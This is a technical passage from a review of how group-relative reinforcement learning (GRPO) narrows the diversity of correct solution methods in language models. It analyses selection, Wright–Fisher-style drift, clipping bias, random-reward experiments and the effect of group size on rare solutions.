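Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reach a similar result by following the ratio between two correct variants. For variants with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they show that one update changes log(p₁/p₂) by an expected amount

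η A⁺ G (p₁ − p₂)

where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout. The factor G appears because they add up the gradients in a group instead of averaging them. The change is positive whenever the first variant is more common, so the gap tends to widen.

Their proof treats A⁺ as a constant, although it varies from group to group. The result survives without this simplification. In a group with k correct rollouts, variant i supplies kyᵢ of them on average. With averaged gradients and the advantages from the previous section, the expected change in the log-ratio is

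η · (average standard deviation of a group's rewards) · (y₁ − y₂)

This holds for groups of any size, so the bias towards common methods does not depend on assuming large groups. It also shows that the divergence must eventually slow down, because the groups' standard deviation falls to zero as the model stops making mistakes. This corrects Lochab and colleagues' conclusion that the divergence accelerates.

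The toy model used to test the mechanism has 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and a separate score for each output. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs of 300 steps, and the entropy among correct outputs fell to about 16 percent of its maximum. With a milder ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the output that started as the most common again dominated every time, and the entropy fell to 32 percent. These runs confirm the algebra, but the toy model's scores are independent by construction. Applying the result to a language model requires assuming that rewards don't depend on the method, that each variant has its own score, and that training uses plain gradient steps.

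### Do rewards ignore the method?

A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards all correct methods equally. Lochab and colleagues prove that any model which puts all its probability on correct answers achieves the highest possible expected reward, however many methods it uses. The reward therefore doesn't require the model to collapse onto one method or prevent it from doing so.

Real methods, however, differ in how often they succeed. Suppose a model uses one method 60 percent of the time and gets the right answer in 80 percent of those attempts. It uses a second method 10 percent of the time and always succeeds with it. The model's other attempts all fail, so its average success rate is 58 percent. The replicator law favours the second method, which is 42 points above average, while the first is 22 points above. The logit-gradient law multiplies these margins by each method's share,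 giving 0.042 for the second method and 0.132 for the first. Under this law, the less reliable method extends its lead at first, and the more reliable one starts to catch up only when the average has risen close to 80 percent.

When one method takes over in an experiment, it can be hard to tell why. The method may have been more common, or it may have been more reliable, in which case even the replicator law predicts a takeover. GRPO's length bias also reinforces a short correct answer more strongly per token than a long one.

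### Does each variant have its own score?

Shared parameters rule this out, so the outcome depends on how an update for one method affects the others. *TraPO* (2025), which trains on both labelled and unlabelled problems, assumes that the gradients of correct answers to similar questions point in broadly the same direction, while those of correct and wrong answers are nearly orthogonal. It presents this as a plausible assumption rather than a measured result. If the assumption also holds for different correct answers to the same question, rewarding one method helps the others.

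Such help need not save the rarer methods. Suppose that raising one correct variant's score by 1 raises every other correct variant's score by ρ. The score of variant i then rises at the rate

κ(p)[ρ + (1−ρ)yᵢ]

The ρ term is the same for all correct variants, so it cancels out of the competition between them. This leaves the original equation with its rate multiplied by 1−ρ. With ρ = 0.6, the competition runs at 40 percent of its original speed. Accuracy also rises faster, so the model loses less variety by the time it reaches a given accuracy, but the most common method still eventually displaces the others.

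A less common method can win if it shares score gains with a related method. Suppose one method supplies 40 percent of the correct answers and two closely related methods supply 30 percent each. If the related methods pass on 80 percent of their score gains to each other and nothing to the third, each gains score in proportion to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54, compared with 0.4 for the initial leader. The winner then comes from the family of methods with the largest combined share. In the earlier shirt problem, writing an equation and dividing by 0.8 in prose might form such a family.

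Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured how similarly a model represents different texts by comparing the feature vectors from which it computes next-token scores. Across distinct samples, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. These averages are far above the zero overlap of independent scores, but they are not estimates of ρ because the samples were not alternative solutions to one problem.

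Tomihari also shows that overlap can itself reduce variety. When the feature vectors have no negative inner products, the part of the update that passes through them favours the rewarded token over every other token, even in other contexts. Since the model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, this tends to make it more confident. The part of the update that changes the features themselves can distinguish between contexts better.

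The pattern of overlap may be fairly stable. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats independent scores as a special case and otherwise assumes that the relative strengths of these interactions stay roughly constant, citing evidence from supervised fine-tuning. The assumption is less secure in reinforcement learning, where the training data changes as the model changes.

### Plain gradient steps and Adam

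The usual optimiser, Adam, divides the recent average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size. If every variant had its own parameter, this could undo some of the frequency dependence. A rare variant's average gradient is proportional to its share, but the root-mean-square size is proportional only to the square root of its share, because most groups don't contain the variant. Adam's step would therefore be proportional to the square root of the share. A variant nine times rarer than another would gain score about a third as fast, whereas with plain gradient steps it would gain score a ninth as fast.

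In a transformer, each weight helps produce many methods and the answers to many prompts, and Adam rescales the weight's combined gradient. If one method supplies nine times as many correct rollouts as another, it contributes nine times as many gradients before the rescaling. Adam therefore cannot correct for each method's frequency separately, although it can change how an update for one method affects the others.

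A transformer trained with Adam does not behave like a table of independent scores, so a real model probably won't reproduce the exact numbers in the worked example. The tendency for common methods to increase their lead is more likely to hold, because it arises from their having more rollouts. It could still fail where reinforcing one method strengthens others unequally, or where methods differ in reliability. A direct test would train the same model with Adam and with plain gradient steps, and compare how the ratios between equally reliable methods change.

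### Cluster counts under plain GRPO

Rad and colleagues looked for the predicted narrowing in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was already trained in reasoning, and Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no reinforcement fine-tuning. They trained both for eight passes through about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. To identify solution methods, they converted the rollouts into vectors with a small sentence-embedding model and grouped nearby vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. They averaged the results over training batches of 256 prompts.

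| | 7B model, before → after | 14B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct correct clusters per prompt | 2.35 → 1.97 | 3.36 → 1.45 |
| Concentration of correct answers (C₊) | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 38.7% → 46.7% | 9.2% → 37.5% |

The number of clusters fell by 16 percent in the 7B model and by 57 percent in the 14B model. These falls are more convincing because accuracy rose. A more accurate model produces more correct rollouts per prompt, which should reveal more clusters if the mix of methods stays the same. The model that started with lower accuracy and more variety had the larger fall, as one would expect from the equation, but two models that differ in size and earlier training are weak evidence for that pattern.

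The clusters may not correspond to distinct solution methods. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, processes only the first 256 word pieces of a text by default, while a reasoning model's rollout can run to thousands. Unless the researchers divided the texts, the clusters would mostly reflect how the answers began. The number of clusters also depends on DBSCAN's distance threshold. With a modified reward that favours rare clusters, the same procedure found an average of 10.25 correct clusters among 16 rollouts of the 14B model. A model is unlikely to find ten distinct methods for most competition problems in 16 attempts, so some of these clusters probably differ only in wording or layout.

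Rad and colleagues also examined one problem more closely, a geometry question from AIME 2025 about a trapezoid with an inscribed circle. They drew 32 rollouts from the 7B model before training and 32 after. Before training, 27 rollouts used the standard method, which combines the height, the area and Pythagoras's theorem. Two used the semiperimeter, two used Brahmagupta's formula for the area of a cyclic quadrilateral, and one used coordinates. After GRPO, 30 used the standard method and two used the semiperimeter. These categories are easier to interpret than the automatic counts, but the fall from five rollouts with alternative methods to two could easily be chance.

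### Countdown, where every solution is known

Clustering is unnecessary when a program can list every solution to a task. Zhou and Li (2026) used one such task, Countdown, in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. The model must use basic arithmetic to make a target number from three or four given numbers. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, it can calculate 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A solver listed every solution and merged those that differed only in the order of addition or multiplication. Coverage is the fraction of the listed solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts, averaged over problems.

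Zhou and Li studied two training runs. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), sampling one rollout per prompt. For the second, they evaluated a public series of models that someone else had trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO.

| | PPO, step 50 → 275 | GRPO, step 25 → 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | 5.1% → 28.5% | 12.1% → 42.9% |
| Solution coverage | 33.7% → 11.1% | 46.7% → 26.8% |
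| Relative fall in coverage | 67% | 43% |

The 43 percent fall is more relevant to group-relative training than the paper's headline figure of 67 percent, which comes from a run without groups. The measured fall also depends on the starting point. Before training, the model used in the PPO run had a coverage of only 9.7 percent because it rarely answered in the required format. Coverage rose as the model learned the format, then fell.

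Some of the later fall in coverage reflects problems that the model stopped solving rather than a narrower range of methods. The PPO model solved 91 of the 150 test problems at step 50, but on 33 of these it no longer gave a single readable answer at step 275. These 33 problems account for slightly more than half of the fall. On the 58 problems that the model solved at both points, coverage fell by about half, from 56.4 to 28.6 percent, which is the better estimate of competition among correct solutions in that run.

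The sampling settings also exaggerate the loss to some degree. Zhou and Li sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. For each token, they also excluded the least likely options, which together held about 10 percent of the probability. A method can therefore disappear from the samples while the model still gives it a small probability. In a separate test, sampling without this exclusion raised coverage at step 275 from 10.8 to 13.8 percent. The best of 20 sampling settings reached 19.4 percent, still well below the 33.7 percent at step 50.

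### Where the alternatives disappear

To find which parts of a solution had become less likely, Zhou and Li gave the models valid solutions written by the solver and recorded the probability of each successive token. In the PPO run, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 before the first arithmetic operator and by 0.28 after it, a ratio of 16. A typical token in the opening became about 90 times less likely, and a typical later token only about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11.

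These ratios are per token, and the opening is short. Over a whole solution, the PPO falls add up to 8.5 in the opening and 3.1 afterwards, so the opening accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. The scripted wording may also have contributed. In the GRPO run, the models gave a typical opening token a probability of about one in 900 at the earlier point, so the script was already unlike their style. Part of the later fall could come from a further change of style and not from a move away from the route itself.

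This problem affects a second experiment less. Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operator of a chosen route, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. They found that the models could often finish routes that they seldom started on their own. At step 275 of the PPO run, supplying the start raised the rate of correct solutions by that route from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. In the GRPO run, the rate rose from 10.4 to 18.8 percent.

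The models had even become better at finishing the rare routes. When given the same kind of opening, the model in the PPO run succeeded 11.3 percent of the time at step 50 and 21.2 percent at step 275. Independent scores cannot explain this improvement. Training on the common routes apparently improved arithmetic that the rare routes also use, even as the choice of opening narrowed. Zhou and Li attribute about a third of the increase in success to changes in which openings the model chose and two thirds to better completion afterward, so selection among fixed variants can explain only part of the gain in accuracy.

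The same experiment partly tests whether the losing routes were simply worse. Zhou and Li identified 28 openings that the model had chosen at least 5 percent of the time at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given these openings, the later model succeeded 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent for openings that had remained in use. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 38 points worse to 13 points better, so the lost routes may have been as reliable as the survivors or considerably less so. Frequency dependence is a plausible explanation for their loss, but the data do not rule out ordinary selection for reliability. Not all lost routes were as easy to revive, since the success rate was only 8.7 percent in a wider set of 276 openings that the later model never chose.

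### How general the narrowing is

Outside Countdown, Zhou and Li compared models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the entropy of the first calculation as a rough measure of how varied the solutions' openings were. Reinforcement learning reduced this entropy by 30 percent in a 7B Qwen2.5 model and by 41 percent in a 14B one. On a problem about baking cookies, the original 7B model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up the same kind of equation.

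The OLMo-3 7B models narrowed much less. Their final reinforcement-learning stage raised average single-attempt accuracy from 50.8 to 61.3 percent, while the entropy of the first calculation fell by only about 10 percent. On the cookie problem, the number of backward solutions fell from eight to six out of 64. The OLMo-3 models had supervised fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning, whereas the Qwen2.5 models started from a base model. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it shows that a given gain in accuracy does not always come with the same loss of variety. This is consistent with the logit-gradient law, in which the loss depends on the starting shares, the starting accuracy and the range of mistakes.

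## Drift: chance changes from finite groups

Under the logit-gradient law, the most common correct method wins. The law does not determine which method wins when two start out equally common, or explain why two runs from the same model can end differently. Both depend on chance, because each update uses only a few rollouts. If a method expected to appear twice in a group happens to appear three times, it is reinforced more than its share warrants.

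### The Wright–Fisher model

Without selection or mutation, the Wright–Fisher model isolates the effect of chance. *Structural Drift* (2010) describes it as a random walk driven by repeated binomial sampling. For an allele with frequency p among N haploid cells, the change in one generation has an average of zero and a variance of

p(1−p)/N

With p = 0.1 and N = 100, this gives the standard deviation of three cells in the earlier yeast example.

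Drift favours no allele, but it reduces variety. The usual measure of variety is heterozygosity, H = 1 − Σ pᵢ², the probability that two random draws from the population are of different types. Two draws from the new generation pick the same cell with probability 1/N. Otherwise they lead back to two independently drawn parents, which differ with probability H. Expected heterozygosity therefore shrinks by the same factor in every generation:

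Hₜ = H₀ (1 − 1/N)ᵗ

In the yeast culture it halves every 69 generations, and the process eventually ends in fixation.

### An effective population size for training

Suppose a trainer adjusted the shares directly. It samples a group of G rollouts, finds that a fraction p̂ belong to some variant, and moves the variant's share from p to p + η(p̂ − p). With η = 1, the sample replaces the old distribution, and the result is a Wright–Fisher population of size G. With a smaller step, the variance of the change is η²p(1−p)/G. This equals the variance in a Wright–Fisher population of size

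Nₑ = G/η²

Biologists call such a number the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast. For G = 8 and η = 0.05, it is 8/0.0025 = 3,200. A typical update moves a share of 10 percent by about half a percentage point, and heterozygosity takes about 2,200 updates to halve. The result is nearly the same if the trainer weights the rollouts by group-normalised advantages and the rewards are fair coin flips, because fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight then have identical rewards and produce no update, and the others have exactly this variance.

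Few prompts receive thousands of updates. Rad and colleagues' coding experiments went through the training data twice, so each prompt supplied two groups. At the settings above, two updates would remove 0.06 percent of the heterozygosity. Drift within a single prompt can therefore matter only if the effective step is much larger than 0.05, or if groups sampled for similar prompts also change this prompt's shares, since all prompts use the same parameters.

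The learning rate η also affects the balance between drift and selection. Each update, selection changes a share by an amount proportional to η, so a given amount of selection takes a number of updates proportional to 1/η. Over those updates, drift adds variance proportional to η/G. A smaller learning rate and larger groups therefore both reduce drift relative to selection.

### Noise in the scores

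GRPO updates scores, which the softmax then converts into shares. Rad and colleagues conclude that GRPO's sampling noise has the Wright–Fisher form, with covariance J(p)/G, where J(p) is the softmax matrix from the earlier equations. Their calculation is correct for the change in scores, but it leaves out the softmax step needed to get the change in shares.

Take two variants and a single score z, the logarithm of the odds of the first variant. Let xᵢ be 1 if rollout i belongs to the first variant and 0 otherwise. One update changes the score by

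Δz = (η/G) Σ Aᵢ (xᵢ − p)

If the rewards are unrelated to the variants, this change has an average of zero and a variance of about η²p(1−p)/G. The softmax turns it into a change in share of about p(1−p)Δz. Squaring the extra factor gives

Var(Δp) ≈ η² [p(1−p)]³ / G

At a share of 1 percent, the score-based variance is about 10,000 times smaller than the Wright–Fisher variance for the same η and G. Part of this difference comes from units, since the two formulas already differ by a factor of 16 at 50 percent. Comparing values within each formula avoids this problem. Between shares of 50 percent and 1 percent, the Wright–Fisher variance falls by a factor of 25 and the score-based variance by a factor of 16,000.

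With more than two variants, the covariance of the shares is η²J(p)³/G instead of the Wright–Fisher covariance, η²J(p)/G. Wright–Fisher noise arises if the trainer divides each sampled update by the variant's share, which is required when sampling the replicator law. Rad and colleagues thus combine the logit-gradient law with the noise of the replicator law.

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) combine the replicator law with Wright–Fisher noise, and the two are consistent with each other. They conclude that GRPO leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged on average, and that chance then moves the model towards one answer or a small subset. This conclusion is sound for a trainer that follows the replicator law, but not for one that takes plain gradient steps.

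In a Wright–Fisher population of 3,200, an allele at 1 percent has 32 copies. Chance changes its frequency by about as much as the frequency itself within about 32 generations, so the allele can easily die out. Under score updates, a rare variant mostly stays near its starting frequency. At the same nominal settings, the same relative change takes about 330,000 updates, or about 20,000 if the steps are four times larger so that the two kinds of noise match at 50 percent.

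Chance can slightly raise the average share of a rare variant. If a variant at 1 percent gains one unit of score, its share rises to 2.7 percent, and if it loses one unit, its share falls to 0.4 percent, so the average is above 1 percent. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for random rewards without clipping. With two options, expected entropy falls when the likelier option has less than 82.4 percent of the probability and rises when it has more. Their proof uses a different update rule, but the threshold is the same for the plain gradient step. In the Wright–Fisher model, by contrast, expected heterozygosity always falls.

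Shared parameters weaken the freezing. In a transformer, rollouts of other methods and other prompts also move a rare variant's score. If that adds a roughly constant amount of noise to the score, the variance of the share is proportional to p² when p is small, instead of p³. The shares of rare variants would then change more than in the model with independent scores, though still less than under Wright–Fisher drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found that two kinds of sequence-generating network, when trained on their predecessors' output, gave some probability to items they had never seen, and so lost diversity more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts.

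### Collapse from equal shares

Selection and drift work together when several correct methods start out equally likely. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied a model that chooses among K good arms, which always earn a reward of 1, and one bad arm, which earns 0. Each arm is a possible choice with its own score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They analysed GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, which here samples one arm per step and uses its raw reward. They prove that, for both methods, if the learning rate is small enough and there is no KL penalty, the share of a single good arm tends to 1 with probability 1.

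Dang and colleagues' proof has three parts. The bad arm's score can only fall, so its share goes to zero. Among the good arms, the expected rise in score is at least as large for an arm with a higher score, so a lead tends to grow or at least persist. As long as no arm dominates, every update has a minimum amount of randomness, which prevents a tie from lasting. They then argue that the expected odds against the leading arm fall at every step, which forces the odds to zero.

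That last argument has a gap. Let u be the change in the leader's score minus the change in a rival's in one update. The update multiplies the ratio of the rival's share to the leader's by e^(−u), so the proof must show that the average of e^(−u) is below 1. It shows only that the average of e^u is above 1, which does not imply this.

The difference matters for REINFORCE once the bad arm has gone, because the average of u is then zero. Suppose two good arms have shares of 90 and 10 percent and the learning rate is 0.1. The leader gains 0.02 in score on its rival when it is sampled, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.18 otherwise. The rival's relative share is multiplied by 1.002 on average.

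The conclusion probably still holds for GRPO. Selection for the leading arm and the random fluctuations both come from groups with mixed rewards, so both weaken as those groups become rarer. With small steps, selection outweighs the fluctuations in this example unless the arms are almost equal.

Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO in a toy model where three correct outputs started with equal shares. In all five runs, GRPO concentrated on a single correct output. It was the same output in three runs, and each of the other two in one run. When one output started with a larger share, GRPO concentrated on it every time, so chance determined the result only when selection favoured no correct output over the others.

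One output's lead probably builds up over many batches, although Lochab and colleagues trace the outcome to whichever output was over-represented in the first. With two correct methods, groups of eight, a learning rate of 0.05 and accuracy held at 50 percent, selection near a tie increases the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares by about 1.2 percent of its current value per update. Chance typically moves it by about 0.012 per update in either direction. Over many updates, the two effects balance at a log-ratio of around 0.08, more than six times the typical effect of a single group. Chance therefore decides the outcome when the methods start nearly even, but a modest initial lead usually outweighs it. A method that starts with 52 percent of the correct answers would win about 84 percent of runs, and one that starts with 55 percent would win about 99 percent.

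### Why silent groups slow the collapse

Dang and colleagues' minimum amount of randomness applies to GRPO only when a group has mixed rewards, and these groups become rare as accuracy nears 100 percent. In groups of eight, 7.7 percent are mixed when 1 percent of answers are wrong, but only 0.8 percent are mixed when 0.1 percent are wrong. When all answers in a group get the same reward, neither selection nor drift can alter the split between correct methods.

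In the single-score model, with groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.05, halving the share of wrong answers from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 760 updates, and halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 percent takes about 7,600. Competition between methods never quite stops, but each further stage takes longer, and a real run may end with several methods still in use. REINFORCE without a baseline does not slow down in this way. It reinforces every correct answer even when all answers are correct, so the scores keep fluctuating.

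### Training on random rewards

If the rewards carry no information about the answers, there is no selection for accuracy, and drift should be easier to see. Separate runs should move in different directions while their average stays close to the starting point.

In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained 7B Qwen2.5-Math models on mathematics problems with random rewards. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one random seed and fell under another. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not clip, while REBEL fits differences in reward by regression. The researchers conclude that heuristics such as clipping and normalisation prevent GRPO from following the true gradient.

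Drift could also move two runs in opposite directions, and a few seeds are not enough to tell a bias from noise. But drift does not easily explain RLOO's flat curves, because RLOO also uses finite groups. When rewards are coin flips, GRPO divides by a standard deviation of about 0.5, which roughly doubles the advantages. At the same learning rate, RLOO should therefore still drift, about half as far as GRPO.

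A simpler test by Oertell and colleagues does point to a bias. They gave the algorithms a choice between two arms that were equally good on average. GRPO tended towards whichever arm was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. Clipping can cause this bias, but normalisation cannot if the rewards are independent of the choice, because every arm's expected advantage remains zero. With the usual threshold, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability after a rise of 20 percent. A token at 1 percent reaches this limit at 1.2 percent, but a token at 90 percent can never reach it, because its probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Random rises and falls would otherwise cancel, so this asymmetry favours tokens that are already common.

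Rad and colleagues ran a larger test with a chance-level verifier, which marked half of all programs as passing whether or not they were right. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Over five runs, average accuracy on 594 validation problems rose by 0.6 percentage points, to 13.4 percent, compared with 8.0 points with a perfect verifier. The 0.6-point gain amounts to fewer than four problems, so the result is consistent with no selection.

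However, we can infer little about the size of drift from this result, because averaging over seeds and problems cancels random gains against random losses. Individual problems could have changed considerably. When a slightly misleading verifier passed 60 percent of wrong programs and 50 percent of right ones, accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. Rad and colleagues note that zero rewards for overlong answers may have added to this fall. Even so, a small systematic difference in reward had a far larger effect on average accuracy than chance did.

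Drift cannot explain the best-known result. In *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and others, 2025), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, adds that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Drift has no preferred direction, so something systematic must have favoured accurate answers to produce such a large and repeatable gain.

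Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping can raise accuracy even when the rewards carry no information. This would happen if clipping favours common behaviour and the model's common way of solving problems is also its most accurate. In their study, that way was reasoning in the style of computer code. In evolutionary terms, this is selection for being common, caused by the optimiser instead of the verifier.

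Chen and colleagues tested this by training the same model with and without clipping, using coin-flip rewards and groups of 16. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

The training runs are stronger evidence than the calculation. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no consistent direction, so its accumulated effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The effect of a bias that always points the same way grows in proportion to the number of updates, so it could make up a 17-fold disadvantage in about 300 updates. But clipping can't explain a gain in runs where it was switched off. Clipping did affect variety, as entropy fell when it was on and rose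 when it was off.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Without clipping, the accuracy of a distilled 8B Llama model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. The model also improved with clipping, while a weaker 1.5B Qwen-Math model did not gain as much. When the researchers trained the 7B Qwen model on harder competition problems, its accuracy resembled a random walk.

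Their explanation compares the total advantage that correct answers receive under random rewards with the total under correct rewards. If 12 of 16 answers are right, correct rewards would give those 12 a total advantage of 3, before division by the standard deviation. Random rewards are expected to reduce this total by 3, leaving an expected total of zero, and the same is true for any number of correct answers. The formula can explain why the strongest models fluctuate less, but not why they would improve.

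Contamination is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training might therefore have brought out memorised answers. The gains that Chen and colleagues found outside the Qwen-Math family are harder to explain this way, unless those models were contaminated too. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

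### Telling drift from selection

Random rewards remove selection for accuracy, but they do not show how much drift contributes to an ordinary run. Three comparisons would help to measure that:

- **Repeated seeds.** Train the same starting model several times and record which method wins on each problem. If three equally reliable methods start with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the correct answers, pure Wright–Fisher drift would make them win in about those proportions. Selection for common methods would make the first win nearly every time.
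- **Group size.** Quadruple G and keep the learning rate and the number of updates fixed. The spread between seeds due to drift should halve. The average change should stay about the same on problems of medium difficulty, but it will grow on hard ones, where larger groups are less often silent.
- **Step size.** Halve the learning rate and double the number of updates. The total effect of selection should stay about the same, while the variance due to drift should halve. Plain gradient steps without clipping would give the cleanest test.

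Accuracy alone is a poor measure for these tests, because two runs can reach the same accuracy by different routes. Countdown would suit the tests well because every solution is known. Zhou and Li followed only one run per algorithm, so their results cannot show whether a run with a different seed would have lost the same routes.

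## Loss of rare correct solutions and the size of the group

If a model uses a correct method in 2 percent of its rollouts, a group of eight will include that method in only about one update in seven. In the other six, training may reinforce other methods without any evidence that the rare one also works. Several research teams have therefore asked how large a group must be to preserve rare solutions, and their answers differ widely.

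### When no rollout uses the method

A variant with share t is absent from a group of G rollouts with probability (1−t)^G. With groups of eight, a variant with a share of 1/G, or 12.5 percent, is absent from 34 percent of groups, and one with a tenth of that share is absent from 90 percent. Lochab and colleagues call 1/G the sampling threshold, and argue that a correct variant far below it gets practically no gradient and cannot recover.

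In the model with independent scores, an absent variant's score doesn't move, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Its share can still change when the other scores move. Let a₊ be the average share of the variants that the right rollouts used, and a₋ the same average for the wrong rollouts. To first order, one update changes an absent variant's share by the fraction

−ησ(a₊ − a₋)

Suppose a model uses a common correct method 48 percent of the time and a rare correct method 2 percent of the time, and makes each of ten mistakes 5 percent of the time. If a group has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers but none that use the rare method, a₊ is 0.48, a₋ is 0.05 and σ is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.05, the rare method loses about 1.1 percent of its share, falling from 2 to 1.98 percent.

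A rare correct method does not always lose probability when it goes unsampled. If one kind of mistake had a share of 50 percent, a₋ would exceed a₊ and the unsampled method would gain slightly. Lochab and colleagues' proof that an unsampled solution always loses probability accounts for rewarded solutions becoming more likely, but not for punished mistakes becoming less likely. Usually, though, the model probably has one leading method and many scattered mistakes, and in that case the rare method does lose.

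### The chance of an update without the rare method

Missing a variant does no harm if the group is silent. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group causes an update and also lacks the rare variant, which they call the tail-miss probability. Each rollout uses the rare correct variant with probability t, another correct variant with probability r − t, or a wrong one with probability 1 − r, where r is the success rate. No rollout uses the rare variant with probability (1−t)^G. That includes two silent cases, in which all the rollouts are other correct answers or all are wrong. Subtracting both gives

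(1−t)^G − (r−t)^G − (1−r)^G

For a success rate of 50 percent and a rare share of 2 percent, the results are:

| Group size | Groups that cause an update | Of these, groups without the rare variant | Tail-miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 96% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99% | 85% | 0.84 |
| 32 | 100% | 52% | 0.52 |
| 128 | 100% | 8% | 0.08 |

The probability peaks at 0.86 with six rollouts, because very small groups are often silent and very large ones usually contain the rare variant. On a problem with a 10 percent success rate and the same rare share, silent groups remain common at larger sizes, so the peak comes at about 20 rollouts. Rarer variants remain at risk in much larger groups. At a 50 percent success rate, a variant with a share of 0.1 percent is missing from 60 percent of groups of 512 rollouts.

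Biological populations have no such peak. Under Wright–Fisher drift, the expected loss of heterozygosity per generation falls steadily with population size, from half in a population of two to an eighth in a population of eight and less than a hundredth in a population of 128. Equally fit cells still reproduce and their frequencies drift, whereas a silent group leaves the model unchanged. Among groups that do cause an update, the chance of missing the rare variant falls steadily with group size, from 96 to 8 percent, as in the biological case. Groups of two therefore protect rare variants only by causing fewer updates.

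### What a rare appearance is worth

The tail-miss probability is the chance that a rare variant goes without reinforcement, but it does not measure how much the variant gains when it appears. Averaged over many groups, the variant supplies 2 percent of the rollouts, whatever the group size. When it appears once in a group of eight, it makes up 12.5 percent of that group, about six times its average share.

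With plain gradient steps and independent scores, the gains exactly offset the misses. Group size affects the expected changes in the scores only through the average σ, which scales them all equally. So as long as the steps are small, larger groups speed up training without changing the mix of methods at a given accuracy, and the rare method's share shrinks even in huge groups.

Group size matters in its own right only if a few large boosts help a variant less than many small ones. Adam can have this effect because its rescaling shrinks occasional large boosts more than steady ones, and larger groups make the boosts steadier. Clipping may also limit how much a variant gains from an occasional large boost.

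### A simulation with 10,000 correct answers

Plyusov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation from Liu, Lu and colleagues' *BroRL* (2025), but with a learning rate ten times higher. The simulated model chooses one of 128,000 actions, each with its own score, and 10,000 of them are correct. At the start, the correct actions together have 63 percent of the probability, and one of them is 7.4 times as likely as each of the others. Plyusov and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 steps with group sizes from 2 to 131,072 and averaged the results over four seeds.

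The retained fraction is the share of the correct actions' initial probability that training has not taken away. A value of 1 means that no correct action has become less likely, and a value near 0 means that a few actions have displaced the rest. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but the retained fraction was high for small groups, collapsed for intermediate ones and was high again for the largest. It stayed near 1 throughout only for groups of 131,072, where an ordinary correct action would appear about eight times at the start.

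The recovery at the largest group sizes probably depends on the optimiser, which was AdamW, a version of Adam, in the original setup. When nearly every correct action appears in every group, all their scores are regularly raised, and Adam raises them by similar amounts despite their different probabilities. Plain gradient steps would raise the score of the initially likelier action at least seven times as fast as that of the less likely one. A transformer also has no separate parameter for each method, so the simulation shows that a danger zone can exist but not where it would lie for a language model. Plyusov and colleagues likewise decline to treat its boundaries as predictions for language models.

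### Group sizes from 2 to 32 in a language model

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 mathematics problems with five group sizes and no KL penalty. They measured pass@1 and pass@256 on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tracked correct solutions that had been rare before training. To find these, they used 800 answers from the original model to each of 256 training problems. They selected the 1 percent of correct answers with the lowest average log-probability per token, which gave 1,263 texts, and measured how much less likely these texts were under each trained model.

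| Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Fall in log-probability per token of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
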